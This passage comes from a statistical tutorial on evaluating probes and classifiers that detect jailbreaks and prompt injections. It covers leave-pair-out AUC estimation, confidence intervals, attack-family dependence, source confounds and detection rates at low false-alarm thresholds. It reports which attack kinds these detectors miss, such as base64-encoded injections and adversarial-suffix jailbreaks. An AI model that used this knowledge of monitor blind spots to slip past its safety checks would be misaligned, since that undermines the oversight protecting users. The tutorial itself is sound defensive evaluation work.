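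| Attacks | Benign prompts | Standard error at AUC 0.90 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 480 | 0.065 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 480 | 0.046 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 1,920 | 0.046 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 480 | 0.030 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 80 | 480 | 0.023 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

The intervals are longer on the lower side because the AUC can't exceed 1. To get them, the analyst converts the AUC to log-odds, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on that scale, and converts back.

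The formula sees only the AUC, but the same AUC can come from very different results. Suppose that 18 of the 20 attacks outscore every benign prompt and the other two outscore none. The AUC is 0.90, but the shares vary much more than the formula assumes, and the standard error is 0.069 instead of 0.046. A method that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 avoids this problem by using the observed shares. If $s_p^2$ is the variance of the attacks' shares, and $s_q^2$ is the variance of the corresponding shares for benign prompts (the share of attacks that outscore each one), then

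$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{s_p^2}{m} + \frac{s_q^2}{n}.$$

This method fails when every attack outscores every benign prompt, because all the shares are then equal and the standard error is 0. The true AUC may still be below 1. If 14% of attacks in the wild were of a kind that the classifier can't tell from ordinary prompts, a sample of 20 attacks would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The true AUC would then be as low as 0.93.

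### What retraining adds

Both formulas assume a fixed classifier, which is right for a prompted judge whose instructions nobody tuned on these attacks. For the probe, they omit the variation that comes from training, because a different sample of 20 attacks would also have produced different probes.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact expression for the variance that includes this effect. In leave-pair-out, the developer holds out each attack in 480 rounds and trains on it in the other 9,120, so it affects the estimate in two ways. For a sample of $N$ examples in total, the leading part of the variance under stratified k-fold cross-validation is

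$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_A}{N}.$$

The first term comes from the examples' own held-out comparisons, the second from their effect on the classifiers they help train, and the third from the covariance between the two. DeLong's formula estimates only the first term. Leave-pair-out has the same three sources of variance, with slightly different weights.

The covariance can be positive or negative, so a formula that treats the classifier as fixed may give a standard error that is too small or too large. An unusual attack might score low when held out and also make the probe worse when used in training, which would make the covariance positive. The covariance would be negative if a low-scoring attack, such as a borderline one, improved the probe when used in training.

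In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation of a simple smoothing classifier, the two omitted terms made up 45% of the leading variance of the Brier score. If they made up the same share for the AUC of the developer's probe, the standard error would be 0.063 instead of 0.046. The true standard error could be quite different, because a probe has thousands of weights and the leading terms may not dominate the variance with so few attacks.

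Repeating cross-validation with new random folds doesn't measure this uncertainty. In Smith and colleagues' data, every run used the same patients, so the spread between runs reflects only the random folds. Measured by that spread, leave-pair-out would have a standard error of 0, since it has no random folds.

### A learner whose result is always 0 or 1

Pahikkala and colleagues constructed a worst case that shows how large the variance can be. Each example has two binary features, the correct label and the result of a fair coin toss. The learning algorithm counts the heads in the whole sample, including the held-out pair. If the count is even, it uses the first feature to rank the pair correctly, and if the count is odd, it ranks the pair the wrong way round.

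Over many samples, the algorithm is correct half the time, so its true AUC is 0.5. But the number of heads is the same in every round of leave-pair-out on a given sample, so the comparisons are either all correct or all wrong, and the estimate is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The developer would need a second sample to discover the problem. If all 9,600 rankings in the first sample were correct, the developer would see no variation between attacks, and DeLong's formula would give a standard error of 0. Pahikkala and colleagues conclude that one sample can't show how large the variance of leave-pair-out is without further assumptions about the learning algorithm.

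No one would build such a classifier on purpose, and Pahikkala and colleagues leave open whether anything like it could arise by accident. But the example shows that no confidence interval works for every classifier. Any usable interval has to assume that the classifier is stable, meaning that changing one or two training examples changes it only a little. Strong regularization makes this assumption more plausible for a probe.

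### Testing whether there is any signal

Sometimes the developer only wants to know whether the classifier has learned anything. For a fixed score, the usual method is the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which compares the AUC with the values expected from random labels. With 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts, a fixed score has an AUC above 0.61 on random labels about 5% of the time.

Leave-pair-out results on random labels can spread more widely than the Wilcoxon distribution. Pahikkala and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that uses one feature and learns only which class higher values indicate. The distribution of its results on random labels is very different from the bell-shaped Wilcoxon distribution.

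The running example shows why. Suppose the algorithm learns the direction from the difference between the class means, and the feature is pure noise. By chance, the 20 attacks may have high values or low ones. A fixed score gets a high AUC in only one of these cases, but the algorithm can get one in either. Its estimated AUC therefore exceeds 0.61 about 10% of the time, twice as often as the Wilcoxon test assumes. The estimate still averages 0.5, because when the class means are nearly equal, leaving out an attack tends to tip the learned direction against that attack, and the estimate can fall to about 0.25.

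Pahikkala and colleagues also simulated ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier on noise, with 1 to 20 examples per class, and again found distributions somewhat wider than Wilcoxon's. They published a table of stricter cut-offs from these simulations, but it covers only data with one or ten features and at most 20 benign examples, so it doesn't apply to the developer's probe.

A permutation test needs no table. The developer shuffles the labels as in Parker and colleagues' test for bias, but uses the whole distribution of AUCs, not just the average. The p-value is the share of AUCs at least as high as the real one, counting the real one. If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the real AUC, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

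The drawback is the cost. A thousand shuffles of leave-pair-out take 9.6 million training runs, or 11 days at a tenth of a second each, and Pahikkala and colleagues say that reliable results usually take tens of thousands of shuffles. Two of the shortcuts from the previous section help:

- In ridge regression, the matrix $G$ depends on the activations but not on the labels. The developer can compute it once, and each shuffle then needs only a new $\alpha$ and the formula for the pairs.
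- With a separate pool of benign prompts, each shuffle takes 20 training runs, so 1,000 shuffles take about half an hour. Each time, the developer must draw the 20 pretend attacks from all the prompts, including the pool.

A small p-value shows that the labels are related to the activations. It doesn't show that the AUC is high, and the relation might have nothing to do with harm. If the attacks came from one website and the benign prompts from another, the probe may have learned to recognize the website. The test is hardly necessary when the estimated AUC is 0.90, because random labels would almost never give such a result, but it is more useful when the estimate is 0.62.

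### Confidence intervals with 10 to 50 attacks

In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every data distribution. Their earlier conference paper (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003) notes that naive estimators may greatly understate it. One common naive method treats the folds as independent and builds an interval from the spread of their AUCs. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, reports simulations with 300 training examples in which 95% intervals from three folds contained the true AUC only 79.7% of the time.

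LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015), in *Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates*, give a confidence interval that requires no extra training. The method is much like applying DeLong's formula within each fold. In large samples, the interval is valid for the average true AUC of the models trained in that run. They tested it with regularized logistic regression on 10 to 200 features. With 500 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 91% of the time. With 1,000 examples, they did so 92% to 93% of the time. The classes were equally common, so even the smaller samples had about 250 positives, over 12 times as many as the developer has.

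*Improved Small-Sample Estimation of Nonlinear Cross-Validated Prediction Metrics* (Benkeser, Petersen and van der Laan, 2020) provides the best evidence at smaller sizes. An ordinary fold may have only two or three positives, too few to show how positives score in general. The paper's method therefore estimates the score distributions from the much larger training set, then uses the held-out examples to correct for overfitting. The simulations used 50 to 500 examples, about half of them positive. The new AUC estimates were about as accurate as leave-pair-out or slightly better. Their intervals contained the true AUC more than 80% of the time at every sample size and approached 95% in the larger samples. In the smallest samples, the standard errors tended to be too small.

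Another approach is to bootstrap the full cross-validation, rerunning it on each resample, which captures the effect of retraining. With 1,000 examples, LeDell and colleagues needed at least 400 resamples to reach 95% coverage, and 100 resamples gave 91%. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) develops a version of this approach and applies it to data on heart attack patients. With 91 features, the estimated AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.771 as the training size grew from 196 to 587, and the 95% intervals were about 0.13 to 0.14 wide.

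For the developer, 400 resamples of full leave-pair-out would take more than four days, but the design with a separate benign pool would take about 13 minutes. A resample often contains several copies of the same attack, and the developer must hold them all out together, or the probe will train on the attack it scores. A resample of 20 attacks contains only about 13 different ones on average, so the probes in the bootstrap are probably worse and less stable than the real one, and the interval may be off as a result. O'Connell and Speiser raise a similar concern about methods that give some training examples extra weight.

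Uncertainty is much easier to estimate for a fixed classifier. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that DeLong's standard error on the log-odds scale gave accurate 95% intervals with as few as 63 examples in total. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores with few defaults, reports that intervals based on the normal distribution work reasonably well with 10 positives but not necessarily with five. Their coverage was still below 95% with 15 or fewer positives. Simple bootstrap intervals were too narrow with 20 or fewer positives.

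A developer with 10 to 50 attacks can therefore use DeLong's method on the log-odds scale for a prompted judge, though with some caution below about 15 attacks. For a trained probe, none of these studies shows reliable 95% coverage with so few positives. It is probably most sensible to compute one interval by applying DeLong's method to the 20 leave-pair-out shares and another by bootstrapping the whole evaluation, then report the wider. Even the wider interval may contain the true AUC less than 95% of the time, and it assumes the attacks are independent, which attacks from the developer's five families are not. With fewer than 10 attacks, it is more informative to list each attack with the share of benign prompts it outscored.

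### Comparing two classifiers on the same attacks

Suppose the developer tests a second probe and gets an AUC of 0.92 instead of 0.90. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.046, but checking whether the two intervals overlap isn't enough to compare the probes. Both are tested on the same attacks, and an attack that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the error cancels out in the difference. If the two estimates have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the difference is about $0.046\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is 0.066 when $r = 0$, 0.029 when $r = 0.8$ and 0.021 when $r = 0.9$. For a difference of 0.02 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, $r$ would have to be almost 0.98.

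For each attack, the developer computes the share of benign prompts that the attack outscores under each probe, and subtracts the first probe's share from the second's. The standard error of the change in AUC is the standard deviation of these 20 differences divided by $\sqrt{20}$. Looking at the individual differences is just as useful. If 19 attacks do equally well under both probes and one rises from outscoring 50% of benign prompts to outscoring 90%, the AUC rises by 0.02. The standard error is also 0.02, and the whole improvement comes from one attack.

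Retraining causes more trouble when comparing two classifiers than when evaluating one. According to *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025), intervals that work well for one algorithm can fail badly for the difference between two. For the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, cross-validation intervals covered the error of one model accurately but missed the difference between two models with slightly different penalties far too often. For some comparisons, this doesn't improve with any amount of data. The true difference between two nearly identical models is tiny, and the variation from retraining may be large in comparison. A developer choosing between two penalty strengths for the same probe is making this kind of comparison.

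Large differences in AUC can also be hard to estimate precisely. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* calculates that if two classifiers have AUCs of 0.9 and 0.7, 446 examples, half of them positive, are needed for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is more than 0.15.

*Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* reports such comparisons in a reasonable way. The test set had 50 patients, 12 with malignant tumours. The researchers compared AUCs with DeLong's paired method and gave intervals for the differences, but they expected statistical power to be too low and said the study was not designed to prove one model superior. A developer with 20 attacks could do the same, and choose between two closely matched probes on other grounds, such as cost or simplicity.

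## Attacks that resemble one another

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that the 20 attacks are independent, but the attacks come from five families of four. Leave-pair-out therefore measures how well the probe recognizes families it has trained on, and it may do much better on those than on new ones. The 20 attacks also carry less information than 20 unrelated attacks would. A related problem is that when attacks and benign prompts come from different sources, the probe can learn to tell the sources apart.

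### Relatives in the training set

When the developer holds out one attack, the other three members of its family stay in the training set. In an extreme case, each family has its own telltale phrase and the families have nothing in common. A probe trained on 19 attacks learns all five phrases, including the one in the held-out attack, so leave-pair-out gives an AUC of 1. An attack from a sixth family contains none of these phrases, so the probe cannot distinguish it from harmless text, and its AUC on such attacks is 0.5.

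Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured a milder version of this effect. Akhi built 5,441 prompts from templates and fine-tuned a small language model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that try to hijack an application built on a language model. About half of the prompts were injections. With a random split, the classifier got every test prompt right, but 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier still caught every test attack of a type it had trained on, even though the wording was new. It caught only 18% of the attacks that hid their instructions in an encoding such as base64, a type it had not trained on.

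When Akhi added 24 examples of the two main missing types to more than 4,000 training prompts, accuracy on a test set of those types and benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Three attacks that resemble one another, out of 19, could easily make a similar difference to the developer's probe.

Some unfamiliar attack families are much harder to detect than others. In *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe trained on plain harmful requests and ordinary prompts had an average AUC of 0.938 over 12 families of jailbreak on Llama 3, but only 0.586 on one family that adds an adversarial suffix to each request. The paper also tested a detector that compares prompts with 1,600 reference prompts. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it caught 0.2% of the prompts in that family. After 200 of the references were replaced with prompts resembling that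 family, it caught every prompt in the family, but its average detection rate on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

New families aren't always harder to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms, when each of four families was left out of its training data in turn. All four families try to extract an application's hidden instructions, so they may have more in common than Akhi's types do. The developer can't assume the same of the five families and has to test it.

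### Twenty attacks that count as eight

Dependence also makes the estimate less precise. If the probe ranks one member of a family badly, it will probably rank the others badly too, so the fourth member adds little to what the first three have shown. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$. Here it is the correlation between the shares of benign prompts that two attacks from the same family outscore. With $m$ attacks in families of size $c$, the effective number of attacks is

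$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(c-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is called the design effect. For 20 attacks in families of four with $\rho = 0.5$, it is 2.5, so the attacks count as eight. Putting the effective number into the Hanley-McNeil formula gives these results:

| Correlation within families | Effective number of attacks | Standard error at AUC 0.90 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
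| 0 | 20 | 0.046 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 11.4 | 0.061 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.073 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.093 | 0.55 to 0.99 |

Medical researchers make the same correction when they measure a patient several times. *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing* evaluates a heart monitor that detects low potassium, using 231 observations from 29 dialysis patients. Because observations from the same patient had a correlation of 0.262, the researchers counted the 231 observations as 82 independent ones.

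More attacks from the same families help very little. With 40 attacks in five families of eight and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number rises from 8 to 8.9, and with five families it cannot exceed 10. With 40 attacks in ten families of four, it would be 16. A developer who can label 20 more attacks should therefore look for new families first.

This correction widens the interval but doesn't change the estimate. It is the only correction needed for a prompted judge that nobody tuned on these attacks, because the judge has no training set that could contain related attacks. The probe's estimate still measures performance only on known attack families, even with the wider interval.

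### Learning the source instead of the harm

Suppose the developer took the attacks from a jailbreak forum and the benign prompts from a set of homework questions. The two sources differ in length, formatting and tone, so a probe can separate them without detecting anything harmful. Holding out one pair doesn't reveal this, because many prompts from both sources remain in training.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs of this in probes trained to separate one public set of harmful requests from one set of ordinary prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests missing from the training data, probes on Llama 3.1 8B caught only 7.5% or 29%, depending on the training set.

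They then had a language model make the requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When a language model paraphrased these to remove the original style, the probes let 83% to 100% of them through. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful data sets. But each of these tests contained only one class, so the results depend on the threshold and can't show how well the probes would have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

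### Holding out whole data sets

The largest test of source effects is Fomin's, which uses 105,000 prompts from 18 public data sets. Fomin merged one small set into another, leaving six sets with only attacks, five with only benign prompts and six with both. For the 11 single-class sets, a classifier can get the label right just by recognizing the source. This is easy, since a linear classifier on the same activations identified the data set 89% of the time.

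Fomin therefore repeatedly trained a probe on all the data sets but one and tested it on the one left out. The drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 mentioned earlier, a gap of 8.4 points (hundredths of AUC), was for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen models. All four models had AUCs above 0.99 in ordinary cross-validation, so those results didn't indicate which probes would lose less AUC on a new data set.

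Fomin tried seven remedies, including training against a second model that predicts which data set an example came from, giving small data sets more weight, and removing the directions in activation space that best identify the source. The remedies changed overall accuracy on held-out data sets by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. Removing the source directions lowered accuracy, probably because the probe also uses some of them to detect attacks. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that source cues cause the gap. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular data sets hardly changed the AUC, because other features carried much of the same information.

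Part of the 8.4-point gap may be pooling bias, though Fomin did not test this. The 0.912 comes from a single list of scores produced by 17 different probes. Leaving out a large set of attacks reduces attacks' share of the training data to about 41%, while leaving out a large benign set raises it to about 52%. Fomin's class weights should cancel most of that shift, but the probes' scales may still differ for other reasons. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out data sets, which suggests that the scales did differ. Five-fold cross-validation also pools scores, but its folds are so large and similar that pooling should hardly matter.

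Fomin's accuracy figures for individual data sets avoid this problem because they compare each score with a fixed threshold, not with another probe's score. For six data sets with official test splits, Fomin compared accuracy on the test split with accuracy when the whole data set was left out of training. The drop ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points (from 94.5% to 69.1%). These figures aren't exact either, because the two accuracies come from different samples and a shift in the scores can reduce accuracy without harming the ranking. The AUCs within the six mixed data sets, which ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, have neither problem because each compares attacks and benign prompts from one unfamiliar source, scored by the same probe.

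Zizzo and colleagues trained each of their classifiers once and tested it on both familiar and unfamiliar data sets, so pooling can't explain the difference. On the unfamiliar sets, the AUC of a random forest using individual words fell from 0.99 to 0.951, and the AUCs of three fine-tuned language models fell by 2 to 5 points. The share of attacks the random forest caught fell more sharply, from 62% to 40%. The loss from unfamiliar sources therefore seems real, but its size varies greatly with the data and the classifier.

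### Spatial leave-pair-out

Geologists have a similar problem when they train classifiers to predict where to find minerals, because neighbouring places tend to be alike. Airola, Pohjankukka and colleagues (2018), in *The spatial leave-pair-out cross-validation method*, adapted leave-pair-out to deal with it. In each round, they hold out one positive and one negative location, and also drop every training location within a distance $r$ of either. They call the dropped area the dead zone. If $d$ is the distance between two locations, the training set for the pair $(i, j)$ is

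$$U(i,j) = \{k : d(i,k) > r \text{ and } d(j,k) > r\}.$$

The rest works as in ordinary leave-pair-out, and $r = 0$ gives the ordinary method.

They tested it on 27 gold deposits and 973 random locations in Finnish Lapland. One classifier used only map coordinates, so it could learn only that gold lies near other gold. Ordinary leave-pair-out estimated its AUC at 0.81. The estimate fell to about 0.5 as the dead zone grew to 30 km, which is the correct value for a classifier that has learned nothing about geology. A classifier using geological measurements still had an estimated AUC of 0.84 at 30 km. Leave-one-out with the same dead zone estimated only 0.70 for this classifier, because that method is also subject to pooling bias.

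A second experiment is even closer to the developer's situation. Airola and colleagues used a finer map, on which each deposit covered several pixels, and counted each of those pixels as a positive example. Under ordinary leave-pair-out, a random forest's AUC was 1.00, compared with 0.79 when each deposit was a single pixel. The forest had trained on other pixels from the same deposit as the held-out pixel. Adding a dead zone removed this advantage.

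The AUC of linear classifiers fell much less, from about 0.87 without a dead zone to about 0.85 with a large one. This is little reassurance for a linear probe, because the geological classifiers had seven features, while a probe has thousands and can fit the peculiarities of each family.

### Holding out families and sources

The developer can use the same approach for text by replacing distance with membership. To compare attack $a_i$ with benign prompt $b_j$, the developer removes the attack's whole family $F(i)$ and all the prompts from the benign prompt's source $S(j)$, trains on the rest, and scores both prompts with the resulting probe:

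$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H\big(f_{-F(i),-S(j)}(a_i) - f_{-F(i),-S(j)}(b_j)\big).$$

If a source contains both attacks and benign prompts, the developer must remove all of them, along with any synthetic variants of those attacks.

Holding out one attack family and one benign source at a time needs far fewer training runs than ordinary leave-pair-out. Suppose the 480 benign prompts come from four sources of 120 each. With five attack families, there are 20 combinations of a family and a source, so 20 probes cover all 9,600 pairs. Each probe trains on 16 attacks and 360 benign prompts.

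The earlier proof still works if whole families and whole sources replace single prompts. If the families and sources are independent draws from wider populations, the estimate is unbiased for the AUC of a probe trained on one fewer family and one fewer source. Losing a fifth of the families may matter much more than losing one attack in 20, so this estimate is probably too low for the deployed probe.

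Scores that are compared with each other must still come from the same probe. If the developer held out one family or one source at a time and pooled all the scores, the base-rate handicap would be $\log(20/360) - \log(16/480)$, or 0.51, almost ten times the handicap in leave-one-out.

The estimate may drop below the ordinary one because each probe trains on fewer prompts, even if the missing relatives make no difference. To separate the two effects, the developer can run a control with the same training sizes, holding out four attacks from four different families and 120 benign prompts drawn from all the sources. Apart from noise, any difference between the control estimate and the one that holds out a whole family reflects unfamiliar families and sources.

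Sometimes all the benign prompts come from one source, and removing it would leave none to train on. The developer then needs benign prompts from another source, preferably the one where the attacks were found.

### How broad a family should be

The definition of a family can change an evaluation's result. In one of Akhi's tests, the classifier trained on 24 attacks of the previously missing types and then caught every attack of those types built from different templates. An evaluation that held out templates would therefore have found no weakness, but holding out whole types showed that the classifier missed most encoded attacks.

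Fomin saw a similar effect with two sets of direct harmful requests. Average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% when Fomin left out each set separately to 44.6% when Fomin left out both together. Leaving out a broader group doesn't always lower results. One set of email attacks became easier to detect when Fomin also left out two related sets.

The developer should define families by the differences expected between known and future attacks. If the next attack will probably use a new technique, all attacks that use the same technique belong in one family, even if different people wrote them. Records of who wrote each attack and where it came from are the best starting point, followed by a search for near-duplicates. This search should include the benign prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another data set. Such copies stay in the training data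 when only one of the data sets is left out.

If there are no records, the developer could imitate the dead zone by removing training prompts whose embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) are too similar to either held-out prompt. Plotting the AUC against the cut-off would show how much the probe relies on similar training prompts. But similarity between texts is harder to interpret than distance on a map, since two prompts can use the same trick in very different words. Measuring similarity with the probe's own activations could also remove the examples the probe needs to learn from, making it look worse than it is.

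The developer should choose the definition before seeing the results. If two definitions seem reasonable, reporting both estimates is better than picking one.

### What five families can show

Suppose the developer gets the following results, where each figure is the average share of benign prompts that the family's four attacks outscore:

| Family | Ordinary leave-pair-out | Whole family left out |
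|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The probe would have been poor at detecting family E if it had never trained on attacks from that family. This is the most useful result, but the average of 0.90 does not show it. The developer should read the four attacks in family E and look for others like them.

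A simple way to get an interval is to treat the five family averages as the data. Their standard deviation is 0.134, so the standard error is $0.134/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.060. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval from 0.73 to 1. This interval ignores the variation from retraining. Resampling individual attacks would miss the variation between families. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that their bootstrap intervals don't measure uncertainty about unseen jailbreak strategies.

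The interval for the average also isn't the range to expect for the next family. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, calculated both kinds of range for a model that predicts death after brain injury, using patients from 35 hospitals. The average AUC within a hospital was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new hospital ran from 0.60 to 0.95. For $K$ groups with average $\hat\mu$, standard error $\mathrm{SE}$ and variance $\hat\tau^2$ between groups, the interval is

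$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2},$$

where $t_{K-2}$ is the multiplier from a t-distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. If all the variation between the five families is real, this gives $0.90 \pm 3.18 \times 0.147$, or 0.43 to 1. The calculation is crude, because it assumes a normal distribution and averages over four attacks are noisy. Even so, it shows that five families can reveal a weakness but can't establish that the probe will detect a sixth.

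### Comparing matched pairs

Besides removing families from the probe's training data, the developer can change which prompts the probe has to tell apart. In *Paired evaluation of machine-learning models characterizes effects of confounders and outliers*, Nariya, Mills and colleagues (2023) used leave-pair-out to evaluate models that predict how strongly breast cancer cells respond to drugs. The cells come in two main subtypes, which often respond differently, so a model could do well just by recognizing the subtype. To check for this, the researchers recalculated the AUC using only pairs of cells from the same subtype.

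The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.77 for the drug alpelisib, and from 0.70 to 0.45, which is no better than guessing, for Torin2. The AUC for palbociclib hardly changed (0.86 and 0.85). In a second study, of Alzheimer's disease, matching patients by age made little difference in most comparisons, even though age and severity were strongly correlated. A model therefore doesn't always learn a confounder that is present in its data.

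The developer can do the same with the leave-pair-out results, without training anything new. Comparing attacks only with benign prompts of the same source, language, length or format shows whether the probe relies on that property. After training on the 24 additional attacks, Akhi's classifier caught 96% of malicious encoded prompts in new formats, but let through only 9% of harmless encoded ones, down from 92%. It had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, which an AUC based on ordinary benign prompts would not reveal.

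Matching only works for properties the developer has thought of and recorded, and there may be few suitable pairs. If six attacks and three benign prompts are in base64, there are only 18 matched pairs. Nariya and colleagues test for differences by counting pairs and report well-controlled error rates. With so few attacks, it is safer to calculate the change for each attack and check whether it is consistent across families.

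A lower AUC on matched pairs doesn't always mean the classifier is flawed. If almost no legitimate users of the product send encoded text, encoding is a useful warning sign, and the AUC on all pairs is closer to what the developer needs. If many do, the AUC on matched pairs matters more.

### Which design to use

The right design depends on what the classifier will face:

| Expected use | Left out of training | Pairs compared |
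|---|---|---|
| More attacks from known families, same benign traffic | The two prompts | All |
| New attack families, same benign traffic | The attack's family and the benign prompt | All |
| New attack families in a new product | The attack's family and the benign prompt's source | All |
| Telling attacks from harmless lookalikes | As in whichever row above applies | Matched pairs only |

Ordinary leave-pair-out is the right choice for the first row. A developer may have found five jailbreak templates in circulation and want to block further uses of them, as in Peng and colleagues' work on rapid response. Future attacks will then have relatives in the training set, so removing a held-out attack's relatives from training would make the estimate too low. Ordinary leave-pair-out also suits attacks that have no families, for example because 20 people wrote them independently.

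Most developers will probably face attacks from both known and new families. Since the AUC is an average over attacks, they can average the two estimates, weighted by each group's expected share of attacks. In the example above, if 70% of future attacks came from known families, the expected AUC would be about $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.90$, or 0.96. The 70% would be a guess, and attackers can change the actual share, so the developer should also report the two estimates separately.

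## Performance at the low false-alarm rates used in deployment

A deployed classifier uses a single threshold, usually a strict one because almost all traffic is benign. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so even an unbiased estimate of it can be a poor guide to how many attacks the classifier will catch.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose one message in 100,000 is an attack, and the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. Ten million messages include 100 attacks, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the benign messages, which is about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of its flags are attacks. This share is the precision, and for a base rate $\pi$ it is

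$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The FPR would have to fall to 0.0009% for half the flags to be right. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

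This problem is familiar from computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with working out the arithmetic for intrusion detection, and cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to true attacks, another 27% corresponded to failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business reason.

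How low the FPR must be depends on the volume of traffic. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious Python packages. At an FPR of 0.1% on the public package repository, the detector raised 2.48 true and 2.18 false alarms a day. For a company that used only 584 packages, the researchers accepted an FPR of 10% because it meant 1.24 false alarms a day.

A chat service with 10,000 false alarms could send every flagged message to a second check. If that check flagged 90% of the attacks and 1% of the benign messages it received, 81 attacks and 100 benign messages would remain. But the second check may be more likely to flag a benign message that the first classifier flagged than most other benign messages.

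### Equal AUCs, different classifiers

Three hypothetical classifiers all have an AUC of 0.95. Classifier A scores 90% of attacks above every benign prompt and ranks the other 10% at random, so its AUC is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5$. Classifier B's scores are normally distributed in both classes, with equal variances and means 2.33 standard deviations apart. Classifier C scores every attack above 95% of benign prompts and below the other 5%.

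| Classifier | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 10% | TPR at FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| B | 22% | 50% | 85% | 93% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Classifiers A, B and C all have an AUC of 0.95, so a leave-pair-out estimate of 0.95 would be correct for each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, A detects four times as many attacks as B, and C detects none.

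Real detectors differ in the same way. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, on four models and 12 families of jailbreak. They set the thresholds on real user prompts and measured the FPR on other prompts from the same source. These are the results for their linear probe, averaged over the families:

| Language model | AUC | TPR at FPR of about 5% | TPR at FPR of about 1% |
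|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% on Llama 3 was the highest average any of the four detectors reached at a 1% false-alarm rate. Another detector had a higher AUC on Llama 3 (0.962) but caught only 17.4% of attacks. Choosing by AUC would have selected the detector that caught less than half as many attacks.

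Results on some single families were close to those of classifier C. On Llama 2, the detector with the 17.4% result caught 11.4% of one family at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at the 5% setting.

Other summary measures can hide the same differences. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares moderation models by F1, which combines precision and TPR at a single threshold. Two models had nearly equal F1 scores on harmful requests, 88.5% and 88.8%. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe requests, the first model caught 46.6% of harmful requests and the second caught 78.6%.

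### Which benign prompts to test on

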